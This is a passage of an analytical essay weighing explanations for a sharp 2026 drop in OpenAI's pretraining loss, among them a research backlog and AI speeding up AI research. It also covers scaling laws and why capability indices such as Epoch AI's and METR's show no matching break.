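Some of the break could be an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz reports that Toby Ord worries about this, and that OpenAI admits the held-out dataset is small. Newer models also train on more code, so they might improve on a code test without improving as much elsewhere. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tested a version of this objection by measuring the losses of 19 openly available reasoning models on code, web text and miscellaneous data. He found that the three agreed closely and supported the same conclusions. This weakens the objection, though OpenAI's training mix may have shifted more than those of the open models. A change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o might also have affected the record, but it happened nearly two years before the break.

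The simplest substantive explanation is that OpenAI had a backlog. According to *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), OpenAI failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, then described a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as the result of two years of research coming together at once. By then the company also had far more computing power than its earlier models had used. Once its pretraining worked again, it could apply the accumulated research and enlarge its models in quick succession. Outsiders usually estimate that the largest training runs take three or four months, so the five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra would have been long enough. gw isn't certain of this explanation, but considers it the default until someone offers a better one.

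Comparing the two companies over a longer period supports gw. GPT-4 and Claude 1 both came out in March 2023, and GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 were the companies' best released models in November 2026. Between those dates, OpenAI's loss fell by 16 per cent and Anthropic's by 24 per cent. The texts differ, so the percentages are only a rough guide, but they fit a company catching up after a long delay better than one that has pulled away from the earlier trend.

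Others think AI has begun to speed up AI research itself. The most detailed evidence comes from capability scores at Anthropic. From August to October 2026, METR's researchers examined the company's internal data and interviewed its staff. According to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026), they estimated that scores on Anthropic's index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable methods gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. METR's best guess was that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, but it had no decisive evidence, and Anthropic's own staff disagreed.

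Readers can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the researchers found most informative. The public scores also have other possible explanations. As nostalgebraist suggested, Anthropic may simply have gotten the gains from reasoning models later than OpenAI did. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), dprkay redrew METR's chart with different trend lines and found that a sudden jump with the Mythos models, followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before, also fit the data quite well.

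Extrapolating the acceleration itself is even riskier. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, points out that if each round of faster research produces AI that speeds up the next round, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. The forecast holds only if the feedback continues at full strength, and the feedback has been recorded for about a year. That is very little evidence compared with the eight powers of ten that gave Kaplan confidence in his inference. The possibility still deserves attention because its consequences would be so large, and because a feedback loop could bend the trend sharply upwards without any sign in earlier data.

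The backlog better explains why the break in OpenAI's loss was so sharp, since gradual help from AI tools would more naturally produce a gradual bend. Both explanations could be true, because AI agents may have helped to repair the pretraining or try out the delayed ideas. If the backlog caused the break, the loss should fall more slowly in 2027 as the backlog runs out, but if AI is doing more and more of the research, the loss should keep falling quickly. Pachocki leans towards the second outcome. According to overfeed.news, he wrote that an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining could conceivably come as soon as 2027.

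Raschka would like to see OpenAI's losses plotted against training compute, which would turn the time trend back into a scaling law. If the 2026 models lie on the same curve as the earlier ones, the improvement came from using more compute. If they lie below it, OpenAI found better methods. OpenAI has not published the figures.

McCandlish disclosed that most of the models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train, a threshold about 320 times GPT-3's compute. According to 机器之心, some of these models advanced the frontier. Anthropic, founded largely by people who published the compute law, therefore reached the frontier with smaller training runs than outsiders had assumed. Kaplan says that better algorithms account for most of the growth in models' ability over the past few years.

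Better methods are compatible with the compute law. In the formula L = (X₀/C)^a, a more efficient method lowers X₀, and adding compute still reduces the loss. But the 2020 experiments covered eight powers of ten in compute while holding the methods almost fixed, so they are no evidence that X₀ will keep falling. Much of the recent progress has depended on X₀ falling. Kaplan adds that compute is still perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because companies need huge amounts of it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. Part of the spending has therefore moved from the final training run to the search for better methods. Scaling laws predict the return only on the training run.

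### Why the capability indices show no matching break

Neither Epoch AI's capability index nor METR's shows a break in trend in early 2026, though one would expect ability to improve faster if the loss had begun to fall seven times as fast. GPT-4.5 had a loss 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's and scored 10 points higher on Epoch AI's index. If the same ratio held, the new rate of loss reduction, 0.156 a year, would add about 56 points a year, four times the 14 that Epoch AI measured.

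Kinniment, Shetty and Brian Goodrich at METR proposed an explanation, as a hypothesis, in a lightly reviewed note on 5 December 2026. As Techkoll summarises it, models differ both in how well they predict text and in how well they use additional output tokens, such as a longer chain of reasoning. Both indices let models write as much as they need, so OpenAI's earlier reasoning models could raise their scores by using tokens better while the loss hardly moved. In 2026 lower loss may have contributed more of the improvement, and scores may have kept rising at much the same pace.

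Ivanov fitted the capability index of 19 open models as a combination of their loss and release date. At the same loss, a model released a year later scored 6.9 points higher (95 per cent interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open models as a group gained 13.3 points a year, so about half of their progress came from something other than lower loss. He warns that closed models may behave differently.

For METR's explanation to work, OpenAI's gains from better use of tokens must have slowed at about the time its pretraining recovered. This could have happened if the company moved people and processors from that work to pretraining, or if the easy gains from reasoning were running out, but the timing would be a convenient coincidence. The indices may also be poor at showing acceleration. Their units come from a statistical model of test scores, and ten points near the top may not represent the same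 increase in ability as ten points lower down. In principle, a fairly simple test would settle the matter. OpenAI's models from before and after February 2026 would do the same tasks with the same strict limit on output tokens. If METR is right, the newer models' scores should show the break that is missing from the indices.
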